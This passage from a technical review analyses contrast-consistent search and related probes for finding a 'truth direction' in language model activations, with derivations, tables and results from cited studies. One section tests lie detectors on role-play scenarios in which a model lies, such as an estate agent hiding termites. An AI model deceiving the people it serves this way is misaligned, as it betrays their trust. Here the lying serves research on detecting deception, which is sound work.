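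On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, LLaMA-7B was right 25.7% of the time without intervention and 25.8% with a random direction added. The CCS direction raised this to 26.2%, the direction of a supervised probe to 27.0%, and the mean difference to 28.8%. The paper's own variant, which gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current question, reached 29.5%. All the gains are small, and the strength of the intervention differed between methods. The mean difference also altered the model's output distribution more than the CCS direction did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27 against 0.06. For these reasons, and because a direction can be good for reading truth but poor for changing what the model does, the low score for CCS is weak evidence that it found the wrong direction.

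The claim that other differences average out is easier to examine in an explicit model of the activations.

### The ideal case for each pair design

Bürger and colleagues average affirmative and negated statements separately, so the means in their formula absorb any constant effect of polarity. When they classify statements, they learn an additional direction from negated to affirmative statements, because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. Writing the effect of polarity as its own term gives

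$$\phi(x) = m + \tau\, t_G + b\, t_P + p\, q,$$

where $m$ depends on the topic and $q$ is the polarity direction. The rest of this derivation is our own.

For an answered question or an inserted negation, the affirmative text has $p = +1$ and $\tau = b$, and the other has $p = -1$ and $\tau = -b$. Their activations are

$$\phi(x^+) = m + b\,t_G + b\,t_P + q, \qquad \phi(x^-) = m - b\,t_G + b\,t_P - q.$$

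The difference vector is $2b\,t_G + 2q$. The polarity term is the same for every pair, so side-wise centring removes it. If $\bar b$ is the average of $b$ over the dataset, the centred difference and sum are

$$2(b - \bar b)\,t_G \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2(m - \bar m) + 2(b - \bar b)\,t_P.$$

Every centred difference vector now lies along the general truth direction, and its sign gives the answer even when the dataset is unbalanced. For example, if 80% of the questions have a true base proposition, then $\bar b = 0.6$, and the centred differences are $0.8\,t_G$ for those questions and $-3.2\,t_G$ for the rest. The sum vectors also contain the answer, along $t_P$, but there it is mixed with topic, and the pairs don't help separate the two.

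The other designs give different directions. In this table, $b$ and $\tau$ are the signs of the first text in each pair, and each sign is positive in half of the pairs.

| Pair design | Difference after centring | Half the sum before centring |
|---|---|---|
| Answered question or inserted "not" | $2b\,t_G$ | $m + b\,t_P$ |
| Swapped predicate, both affirmative | $2b\,(t_G + t_P)$ | $m + q$ |
| Swapped predicate, both negated | $2b\,(t_P - t_G)$ | $m - q$ |
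| Denied complement | $2\tau\,t_P$ | $m + \tau\,t_G$ |

Swapping the predicate keeps polarity fixed, so $q$ cancels even without centring. But base truth and statement truth reverse together, so the difference vector combines $t_G$ and $t_P$, and adding more affirmative pairs cannot separate them. If the swapped words also differ in subject matter, as "star" and "planet" do, that also remains in the difference vector.

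A probe that points along $t_G + t_P$ may fail on negated statements. Among these, the difference between a true and a false statement is $2(t_G - t_P)$, and its product with the probe's direction is

$$2\,(t_G - t_P)^\top (t_G + t_P) = 2\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right).$$

If the two vectors have the same length, the probe cannot distinguish true denials from false ones, and if $t_P$ is longer, the probe reverses them. Using both kinds of swapped-predicate pair would give both vectors, as would combining affirmative swapped-predicate pairs with inserted negations.

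With swapped predicates, the order of the two sentences also has to be randomised before centring. If the true sentence always comes first, every difference vector contains the same term $2(t_G + t_P)$, and side-wise centring removes it along with everything the experimenter was looking for. In answered questions, the order of the two texts follows the answer word, so which side is true depends on the facts.

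In the ideal case, every centred difference for an answered question is a multiple of $t_G$, so any probe direction that is not orthogonal to $t_G$ classifies every question correctly once someone has chosen its sign. A random direction would therefore score 100%. Random directions did far worse in the tests by Fry and colleagues, so real difference vectors must contain a good deal besides $t_G$.

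Bürger and colleagues infer that some features correlate with truth only within a topic, and these probably contribute to the difference vectors. After they removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from those statements did not carry over to other topics. If statements about topic $i$ have such a feature $f_i$, which reverses when the truth value does, their centred differences are $2b\,(t_G + f_i)$. Adding more pairs about cities would then give a more precise estimate of $t_G + f_i$, not of $t_G$ alone. Bürger and colleagues therefore balance their training data across topics, which helps as long as the features point in different directions.

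### A second factor that reverses

Other factors can reverse within every pair whatever the topic. Take reviews whose sentences differ in both truth and sentiment, and let $r$ be $+1$ if the first text is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Suppose that both texts in a pair always have opposite sentiment, and that truth and sentiment are balanced. Half the centred difference vector is then

$$d = \tau\,t_G + r\,v,$$

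where $v$ is the sentiment direction. Let $t_G$ and $v$ be orthogonal, with lengths 1 and 1.5, and let $\tau$ and $r$ have a correlation of 0.5. For balanced signs, this means that they agree in 75% of pairs.

One could hope that the largest variation among the difference vectors would be truth. In coordinates along $t_G$ and $v$, their covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

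Its larger eigenvalue is about 2.60, so the first principal component accounts for 80% of the variance. That component is approximately $(0.42,\ 0.91)$, and its cosine similarity with the truth direction is only 0.42. A pair's score along it is $0.42\,\tau + 1.36\,r$, and the second term always determines the sign. The component therefore detects sentiment, but it classifies truth with 75% accuracy because $\tau$ and $r$ have the same sign in 75% of pairs.

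The accuracy becomes more misleading as the correlation between truth and sentiment rises. At a correlation of 0.9, the component follows sentiment in every pair and has a cosine of only 0.54 with truth, but its accuracy is 95%. If truth and sentiment are uncorrelated, the component is purely sentiment and its accuracy falls to 50%. Something similar may explain why Schouten and Bloem found truth in the second component rather than the first at the full stop after statements about cities.

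In this example, any direction within about 34 degrees of $t_G$ classifies every pair correctly, because the truth term is then the larger of the two. Perfect accuracy on a dataset therefore does not show that a probe has found the truth direction exactly, and an inexact probe could fail on texts with stronger sentiment.

Labels alone do not solve the problem either. The mean difference between true and false texts, which Rajendran and colleagues expected to point along truth, is proportional to $t_G + 0.5\,v$. Sentiment does not average out, because it favors the true side in 75% of pairs. The cosine with truth rises to 0.80, but a pair's score along this direction is proportional to $\tau + 1.125\,r$, so it still follows sentiment and is still right 75% of the time. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix corrects for the correlation and returns the truth direction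 exactly, but this requires labels, because the mean difference cannot be computed without them.

### When independent component analysis would help

Principal components depend on which factor produces the most variance, but independent component analysis relies on independence, so the lengths of $t_G$ and $v$ don't affect it. If truth and sentiment are independent in the dataset, the difference vectors fall equally often on the four corners of a rectangle, at $(\pm 1, \pm 1.5)$. Rescaling the rectangle to a square gives the earlier example of two independent signs, where the method can rule out any rotation that mixes them.

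Linearity is essential here because $\tau$ and the product $\tau r$ would otherwise describe the data equally well. The method cannot return the product because the product is not a linear function of the difference vector. The two directions must also be linearly independent.

With a correlation of 0.5, the corners are no longer equally likely, and no linear change of coordinates makes the two factors independent, so a method that assumes independence has no correct answer to find. Even so, only two directions in the plane give scores with exactly two possible values, and those scores are $\tau$ and $r$, up to scale. A search for two-valued scores could in principle find both without assuming independence, although noise would blur them in real activations. With a perfect correlation, no method can separate the two factors, because all the differences lie along $t_G + v$.

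The same reasoning applies to agreement with a quoted speaker such as Alice, which reverses along with truth when the answer to a question is switched. If the model represents agreement along its own direction, the correlation between agreement and truth depends on how often Alice is right. At 50% the two are independent, and at 75% their correlation is 0.5, as in the reviews. An experimenter who writes Alice's opinions can choose that rate. The dataset also determines how truth correlates with reversing factors that nobody has thought of, but the experimenter cannot check those correlations.

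Even a perfect separation leaves the order and signs of the two coordinates undetermined, so truth could be either coordinate, with either sign. Two labeled questions would be enough to identify it if the coordinates have the same sign on one question and opposite signs on the other. The first label rules out two of the four possibilities, and the second rules out one of the remaining two.

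## What the CCS objective selects among the directions left open

When truth and another factor both reverse within every pair, a linear probe can track either one or a mixture. CCS uses no labels, so which of these it learns depends on its loss. Burns and colleagues expected the loss to favor truth, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves two theorems that undermine this expectation.

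### Any feature of the questions can minimise the loss

Theorem 1 starts with any feature $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. For example, let $h(q) = 1$ if the question mentions an animal. Now take a probe that outputs $h(q)$ on the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q)$ on the "No" text. Its two outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The final CCS prediction is

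$$\tfrac12\big[h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big] = h(q).$$

This probe has the lowest possible loss, but it detects only the earlier product $s \cdot p$, where $s$ indicates whether the question mentions an animal.

Theorem 2 applies to imperfect probes as well. Take any probe and any target feature $g$. Where the probe's prediction agrees with $g$, leave its outputs alone. Where it disagrees, replace both outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ by $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which reverses the prediction. The consistency loss stays the same because

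$$\big[(1-p^+) + (1-p^-) - 1\big]^2 = \big[p^+ + p^- - 1\big]^2.$$

The original confidence loss can change, however. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, it is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, but after the replacement they are 0.1 and 0.8, and it is 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version,

$$\min\{p^+,\ p^-,\ 1-p^+,\ 1-p^-\}^2,$$

which is 0.01 in both cases. They have another reason to prefer it. Among probes that give the same output on every text, the original loss favors 0.4, although nothing justifies a preference for low outputs. The symmetric loss treats 0.4 and 0.6 alike. With this version, every probe has a counterpart that makes arbitrary predictions at exactly the same loss. (The proof overlooks exact ties: if the average is 0.5, the replacement leaves the prediction unchanged.)

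Both theorems assume that a probe can give any output on any text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe of the permitted form may be unable to produce the outputs the theorems require, and that training may not find such a probe even if one exists. The theorems therefore refute the claim that the loss alone identifies truth, but they don't predict what a linear probe will learn.

Some evidence suggests that CCS learns more than an arbitrary feature. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, often with different answer words. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on this test, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that detected animals would be unlikely to transfer from product reviews to common-sense questions. But a probe for another general feature, such as what most people would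 answer, could also transfer.

### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe on a $d$-dimensional activation has only $d + 1$ adjustable parameters. Below, we give our own count of how many pairs it takes to use up these degrees of freedom.

Write the probe's scores on the two centred activations of pair $i$ as

$$u_i = \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+), \qquad w_i = \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-).$$

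The consistency loss is zero exactly when $u_i + w_i + 2c = 0$ for every pair. Side-wise centring makes the $u_i$ and the $w_i$ each average to zero, so $c$ must be zero. To make the probe answer "Yes" to a chosen set of questions, we can require $u_i = m_i$ and $w_i = -m_i$ for those questions and the opposite signs for the rest, where each $m_i$ is positive. This gives two equations per pair.

Because of the centring, the equations have a solution only if the $m_i$ for "Yes" questions have the same total as those for "No" questions. We can choose such $m_i$ whenever the labeling contains at least one of each. Two of the $2n$ equations are then redundant. If the activations have no other linear dependencies and $2n - 2 \leq d$, some $\theta$ satisfies all of them. Scaling up $\theta$ pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 and the loss towards zero. So with few enough pairs, a linear probe can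 fit any labeling of the training questions except all "Yes" and all "No".

Fry and colleagues trained on 600 pairs per dataset and give 1,024 as an example of the number of dimensions, for which the limit is 513 pairs. Six hundred pairs exceed it, but the restriction is weaker than the equations suggest, because an answer depends only on the sign of a score, not its size. Requiring zero consistency loss removes 599 dimensions and leaves 425. By Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem, planes through the origin can divide 600 points in general position in 425 dimensions in almost every possible way. A linear probe could therefore fit almost any labeling of these 600 questions with a loss close to zero. This remains true up to about 680 pairs. Beyond 1,024 pairs, no direction has exactly zero consistency loss unless the activations are specially arranged.

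Identifiability concerns the case of unlimited pairs. In that case linearity does restrict the probe, because it can detect a product $s \cdot p$ only if the model represents that product along its own direction. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this leaves only a few candidates, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting text. They cite work by Roger, who constructed several different probes with low loss and high accuracy.

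CCS often works with far fewer pairs than dimensions. Burns and colleagues trained it on $k$ pairs for increasing values of $k$, averaging over 32 random samples, and found that even one pair was sometimes enough for good accuracy, though results varied a lot between datasets. One pair excludes almost no directions, so the accuracy must come either from something that biases training toward some of the remaining directions or from many directions already being accurate.

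### Why the confidence term matters more

Schouten and Bloem trained probes with one of the two loss terms removed. The table shows mean accuracy over 30 random starts with the symmetric confidence loss, on the datasets where CCS had worked well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, trivial solutions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
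| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Removing the confidence term lowered accuracy far more than removing the consistency term did. But the consistency term made the results more stable. On IMDB, the standard deviation between starts was 9 points with the confidence term alone and less than one point with both terms.

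The confidence term is usually explained as a way to prevent a probe from outputting 0.5 everywhere. A linear probe can do this if $\theta$ has zero length or points in a direction in which the training activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing those directions from the data. This did not restore the accuracy (last column), so the confidence term must do something else.

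The reason is that the consistency loss can be low along directions where the scores vary only a little. For scores near zero, $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$, so with $c = 0$ the loss is approximately $(u_i + w_i)^2/16$, which is small whether or not the two scores have opposite signs. Suppose one direction gives a pair the scores 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives it 3 and $-2$. Only the second direction separates the two texts by sign, but its consistency loss is about 0.005, compared with 0.00006 for the first. The symmetric confidence loss reverses the ranking, at 0.002 for the second direction and 0.245 for the first.

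The confidence term rewards large scores, and a probe of fixed length gets these along the directions where the activations vary most. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on IMDB, where probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained on consistency alone hardly overlapped with the leading components, and probes trained on the full CCS objective fell in between.

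In the earlier reviews where truth and sentiment both reverse, the truth direction has length 1 and the sentiment direction has length 1.5. Both directions are perfectly consistent, so only the confidence loss distinguishes them. For a probe of length 2, this loss is $\sigma(-2)^2 \approx 0.014$ along the truth direction and $\sigma(-3)^2 \approx 0.002$ along the sentiment direction, so CCS would favor sentiment. If the probe could grow without limit, both losses would approach zero and the difference between them would almost vanish, so the outcome also depends on when training stops. The same preference for prominent features probably explains why distracting features displaced truth in some of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

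### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should be consistent relative to how much the activations vary along its direction. For a direction $\theta$, define three averages over the pairs:

$$S = \mathbb{E}(u+w)^2, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}(u-w)^2, \qquad T = \mathbb{E}(u^2+w^2).$$

$S$ measures what the two texts share along $\theta$, $D$ measures how they differ, and $T$ is the total variation. In the numerical example above, $S/T$ is $0.03^2/(0.02^2+0.01^2) = 1.8$ for the weak direction and $1^2/(3^2+2^2) \approx 0.08$ for the strong one. Minimising $S/T$ therefore picks the direction that separates the two texts.

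This minimisation has an exact solution. Let the rows of a matrix $C$ be the sum vectors, and let the rows of $X$ be the centred activations of all the texts. The best direction satisfies

$$C^\top C\,\theta = \rho\, X^\top X\,\theta$$

with the smallest possible $\rho$, where $\rho$ equals $S/T$. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves without a random start. If the data have empty directions, these have to be removed beforehand. The value of $\rho$ is easy to interpret. If the scores on the two sides have equal variance, it is one plus their correlation, so it is 0 for an exact reversal, 1 for unrelated scores and 2 for identical ones. A second version minimises the difference $S - T$, which leads to an ordinary eigenvalue problem.

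| Dataset and token | CCS, median (range) | First component of differences | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98% (98–99%) | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 93% (92–93%) | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| SNLI, answer token | 86% (49–90%) | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| RTE, answer token | 50% (46–61%) | 49% | 50% | 50% |

Where CCS was reliable, both versions matched it almost exactly, which supports the view that CCS approximately optimises relative consistency. Where CCS varied between starts, both versions fell within its range.

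The full list of eigenvalues also shows whether one direction stands out. On Amazon reviews, one direction was clearly more contrast-consistent than the rest, while on SNLI several had similar eigenvalues. Schouten and Bloem found this second pattern in the same datasets where CCS was unreliable. When several directions have similar eigenvalues, a random start can lead CCS to any of them. Even a single outstanding eigenvalue does not identify its direction as truth, and on COPA the leading direction tracked sentiment.

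Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to obtain separate directions for classifying statements and for changing the truth value that the model represents, but the method returns the same direction for both. The best direction for classifying should ignore whatever the texts share, so it should be at right angles to the sum vectors, while the best direction for intervening should point along the difference vectors. These directions differ if the model represents truth at an oblique angle to another feature. The method doesn't separate them because $S + D = 2T$ for every $\theta$, so minimising the shared part relative to the total also maximises the differing part relative to the total.

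Relative consistency also fails to resolve the choice between truth and sentiment. In the noiseless example, both directions reverse exactly, so both have $\rho = 0$, and so does every mixture of them. The ratio version has no basis for choosing. The difference version still prefers large variance, and when every reversal is exact it returns the first principal component of the difference vectors, which we found to follow sentiment. Noise would break the tie in the ratio version. If independent noise of equal strength $\eta^2$ affects each side in every direction, then along a direction whose reversing part has variance $V$,

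$$\rho = 1 - \frac{V}{V + \eta^2},$$

which is smallest where $V$ is largest. That again gives the component that follows sentiment. Truth would win only if it stood out more clearly from the noise. This argument is ours, and it suggests that making consistency relative changes how the method measures prominence without tying prominence to truth.

### How much the loss adds to the pairs

If prominence decides the outcome, simpler methods that look for prominent directions should do about as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues tested two that use only the difference vectors. One takes the vectors' first principal component, and the other searches for a direction along which they form two separate groups. Their accuracies averaged 70.1% and 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the predictions of CCS and of the first principal component agreed more often than their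 accuracies alone would imply. They conclude that contrast pairs combined with standard unsupervised learning account for much of the performance, as Fry and colleagues had argued.

The similarity is less surprising once we expand the quantity that principal component analysis maximises:

$$D = \mathbb{E}(u-w)^2 = \mathbb{E}(u^2 + w^2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}(uw).$$

The first part rewards large scores, much like the confidence term, and the second rewards scores with opposite signs, much like the consistency term. So even a method with no explicit rule about negation favors directions along which scores change sign within a pair. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Belrose and colleagues.

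Principal component analysis can still fail where CCS succeeds, as the table shows for cities and Amazon reviews at the full stop. Suppose scores along one direction have variance 10 on each side and are unrelated between the two texts, while scores along the truth direction have variance 4 and reverse exactly. Then $D$ is $10 + 10 = 20$ for the unrelated direction and $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$ for truth, so principal component analysis chooses the unrelated direction. The ratio $S/T$ is 1 for the unrelated direction and 0 for truth. Schouten and Bloem think something like this happened at the full stop. So on average the pairs account for most of the accuracy, but on some data the way a method uses them makes the difference between 51% and 98%.

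Fry and colleagues placed such methods on a common scale. Their midpoint-displacement loss, for a probe of length 1, is

$$\lambda S - (1-\lambda)D, \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1.$$

The "midpoint" is half the sum vector and the "displacement" is the difference vector. At $\lambda = 0$, minimising this loss gives the first principal component of the differences. At $\lambda = \tfrac12$, it gives the difference version of relative consistency, because $\tfrac12(S - D) = S - T$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, minimising the loss favours directions with almost no shared variation, and the displacement serves mainly to choose among them.

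For each dataset and model, Fry and colleagues searched for the $\lambda$ that gave the direction most similar to CCS. It was always between 0.90 and 0.99. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions, compared with 0.78 between different CCS runs and 0.17 between CCS and the first principal component. A high $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on the shared part, but this can still be consistent with the finding that the confidence term matters more. So many directions have almost no shared variation that a small weight on displacement can determine which one is selected. The two texts also share most of their content, so $S$ and $D$ are probably on different scales, and $\lambda$ does not directly measure the importance of the two terms.

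The $\lambda$ that imitates CCS is not always the most accurate one. Choosing $\lambda$ to maximise accuracy on labeled training data gave an average test accuracy of 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the gap was largest for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where CCS reached 52.3% and the best setting, $\lambda = 0$, reached 78.3%. Separate CCS runs on BoolQ had a cosine similarity of 0.81, so CCS kept finding much the same wrong direction. Agreement between random starts is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth.

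### When most answers are the same

All the methods so far begin with side-wise centring, which removes part of the truth signal if one answer is more often correct than the other. Let $\beta$ be the average of the base truth $b$. In the linear model of the previous section, half the centred difference vector is $(b - \beta)\,t_G$. Since $b^2 = 1$, the variance of its coefficient is

$$\mathbb{E}(b-\beta)^2 = 1 - \beta^2.$$

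If 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", then $\beta = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the variance falls to 0.36. A balanced factor that reverses independently of truth keeps its full variance.

The next table gives our calculations for several degrees of imbalance. The scores are for the "Yes" text along a truth direction of length 1, and we assume a probe of length 2 in the last column.

| Correct answers, "Yes"/"No" | Score if "Yes" is correct | Score if "No" is correct | Truth variance | Confidence loss |
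|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| 70/30 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| 80/20 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 | 0.077 |
| 90/10 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 | 0.145 |
| 100/0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.250 |

Imbalance can make the method choose a direction other than truth. Suppose a second, balanced factor reverses in every pair with variance 0.5. Principal component analysis selects truth until the imbalance reaches about 85/15. For CCS, the confidence loss along the second factor is 0.038, so if it had to choose between these two directions, the two would tie at 70/30 and CCS would select the second factor beyond that. CCS is more sensitive because imbalance leaves most pairs with scores close to zero, where the confidence loss is high.

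Imbalance also lowers accuracy when the direction is correct but the scores are noisy. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, 98% of answers are still right in the balanced dataset. In the 90/10 dataset, about a third of the "Yes" questions get scores on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 69%, below the 90% from answering "Yes" every time.

Angsten and Hays describe the same problem in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* and test it on real data. In their schematic example, one third of the "Yes" texts are true and the strength of the truth signal varies between pairs. Centring reverses one pair in three, so even the correct direction is right only 66.7% of the time. For their experiments, they took datasets from the original CCS study and removed questions with one of the two answers to create the desired imbalance.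 On IMDB, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. Angsten and Hays describe CCS as surprisingly robust on some datasets.

These results fit the calculation reasonably well. Truth keeps 84% of its variance at 70/30, so a method that relies on variance should tolerate moderate imbalance, and where it fails should depend on how strong the competing factors are in each dataset. On IMDB, both accuracy and AUC declined. Centring moves all the scores on one side by the same amount, which can give them the wrong sign but does not change their order. AUC depends only on the order, so its decline suggests that CCS had also found a worse direction.

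The original experiments could not have revealed this problem because Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset. Farquhar and colleagues also used balanced datasets unless they stated otherwise. Each contrast pair contains one true and one false statement, but this does not ensure that "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, and an experimenter needs labels to check. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether proposed plans would be catastrophic, where the answer should almost always be "No". If one plan in a hundred were catastrophic, centring would leave about 4% of the truth variance.

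## Measuring which factors remain mixed with truth

The theory lists factors that a probe could detect instead of truth, but only experiments can show which of them affect probes in real language models. Most of these experiments vary one factor independently of truth and check whether the probe's output tracks that factor or truth.

### Polarity and base truth

Bürger and colleagues collected statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the classes of animals, and negated each one. They learned the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ from labeled activations in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Projecting activations onto $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Along $t_P$, the AUC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, where false statements scored above true ones. Five other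 models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

A linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$, which fails on negated statements. This may explain some of the results in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). According to the summary in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that neither CCS nor a supervised probe generalised to negated versions of the data, even when the training data included negated statements. The mixture doesn't explain why the probes failed in that case. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data was enough to produce a direction that worked for both affirmative and negated statements, which conflicts with Levinstein and Herrmann's result.

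Bürger and colleagues also compared CCS, trained on pairs of statements with and without "not", with three supervised methods, including their own. Their method learns $t_G$ and a separate polarity direction, then fits a classifier to the scores along both directions. They tested the methods on topics left out of training and on role-playing scenarios in which the model sometimes lied, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. From 208 responses to the scenarios, they selected 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

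| Method | Training labels | Unseen topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | none | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |
| Logistic regression | truth | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Difference of means | truth | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | truth and polarity | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |

In the ideal linear model, pairs made by inserting "not" isolate $t_G$, so CCS should have done as well as the other methods. Its lower accuracy suggests that real difference vectors contain other factors. CCS also varied far more between random samples of the training data. However, accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along $t_G$, and most errors of Bürger and colleagues' method came from a misplaced threshold. Logistic regression had a worse direction, with an AUC of about 0.86. For CCS, we can't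 tell from its accuracy alone whether the errors came from the direction or the threshold.

### When base truth is the larger signal

Vicidomini studied a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four versions of each fact: true and false, affirmative and negated. A direction fitted to the affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements of other facts, but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it ranked false statements above true ones in about 92% of pairs. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements, so the model still represented their truth.

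Vicidomini then took true/false pairs of both polarities and found the direction along which their differences vary most, without using polarity labels. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$, even though the statements in every pair differ in truth.

The linear model explains why. Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones:

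$$t_A = 2(t_G + t_P), \qquad t_N = 2(t_G - t_P).$$

Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between them. If we assume that $t_A$ and $t_N$ have equal lengths, then $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal and

$$\frac{\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2} = -0.415, \qquad \frac{\|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2} = \frac{1.415}{0.585} \approx 2.4.$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, the differences then vary along $t_G$ and $t_P$ in proportion to the squared lengths of these vectors. Base truth accounts for about 71% of that variance, so $t_P$ is recovered first. The calculation also fits the AUC of 0.079, because a probe along $t_G + t_P$ ranks false denials above true ones whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. The calculation is only approximate, since Vicidomini measured the cosine at layer 14 and recovered $t_P$ at layer 15.

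The method recovered base truth, although Vicidomini calls $t_P$ the polarity direction. The two sentences in each of these pairs have the same polarity, so subtracting one from the other would cancel a direction that only marked polarity.

Statement truth was the larger signal in two other studies. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false statements separately within each topic and polarity, then computed the principal components. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $t_G$, and the second 0.97 with $t_P$. Schouten and Bloem applied the difference version of relative consistency to their four statements per city in Llama-2-7b. Their first direction separated statements by statement truth, the second by base truth and the third by polarity. (The method always returns orthogonal directions, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the model represents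 the three signs orthogonally.) Which sign comes first therefore depends on the model, the data or both, so rank alone does not identify truth.

It is also unclear what $t_P$ represents. In most of these datasets, base truth correlates with word association, which "not" leaves unchanged. A direction for word association would therefore have a high AUC on affirmative statements and a low one on negated statements, just like $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues found that comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. They suggest that the model treats these sentences as neither affirmative nor negated. The result would also fit a direction for word association if association is a poor predictor of which number is larger. No experiment here distinguishes the two explanations.

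### Different kinds of facts

A single direction also works less well when the statements are more varied, as Vicidomini's comparison with a full probe shows.

| Pairs | Single direction, AUC | Full probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The drop from the first row to the second probably reflects facts that the model doesn't know, because both methods got worse by a similar amount. In the third row, the full probe hardly changed, but the single direction lost another 0.154. Vicidomini concludes that the direction of truth varies with the kind of fact. This fits the topic-specific features that Bürger and colleagues inferred, but the full probe also has the advantage of learning from labels.

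### Sentiment

COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning, describes an event and asks which of two choices is more likely to be its cause or effect. Both texts in a contrast pair contain both choices and differ only in the number of the selected choice. CCS did poorly on COPA, with a median accuracy of 55% and a best of 68% over 30 random starts using activations from the answer token.

Schouten and Bloem examined the eigenvectors to find out why. Two eigenvalues stood out, but classifying by the leading direction was only 53% accurate. The pairs with the most extreme scores along this direction suggested what it measured instead. After "The host served dinner to his guests," the answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. When the prompt described a man cutting in line, confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him scored −2.9. The direction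 appeared to measure how unpleasant the selected answer was.

Schouten and Bloem's second direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run, and they conclude that it probably represents truth. The evidence for both interpretations is limited. They identified sentiment by reading examples, not by measuring how well the direction predicts sentiment labels, and a direction with 70% accuracy could also reflect factors other than truth. Someone without labels would also have had no reason to prefer the second direction to the first.

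The sentiment of the selected answer is a natural case of the products $s \cdot p$ described earlier. Both texts in a pair share a sign for whether choice 1 is the more pleasant one. Multiplying that sign by the selected number gives the sentiment, which reverses within the pair as truth does.

### Inserted words

Farquhar and colleagues created such a product on purpose. Each text contained a movie review followed by a sentence calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". They ended both texts in a pair with the same irrelevant word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. They trained the methods on activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla-70B, using 50 random seeds for each method.

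The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Principal component analysis and clustering instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS results fell into two groups, and in one of them many seeds identified the inserted word 100% of the time. The sentiment of the review was still visible in the activations, though less prominent, and supervised logistic regression worked well in all of the study's experiments, so the model had not lost the information.

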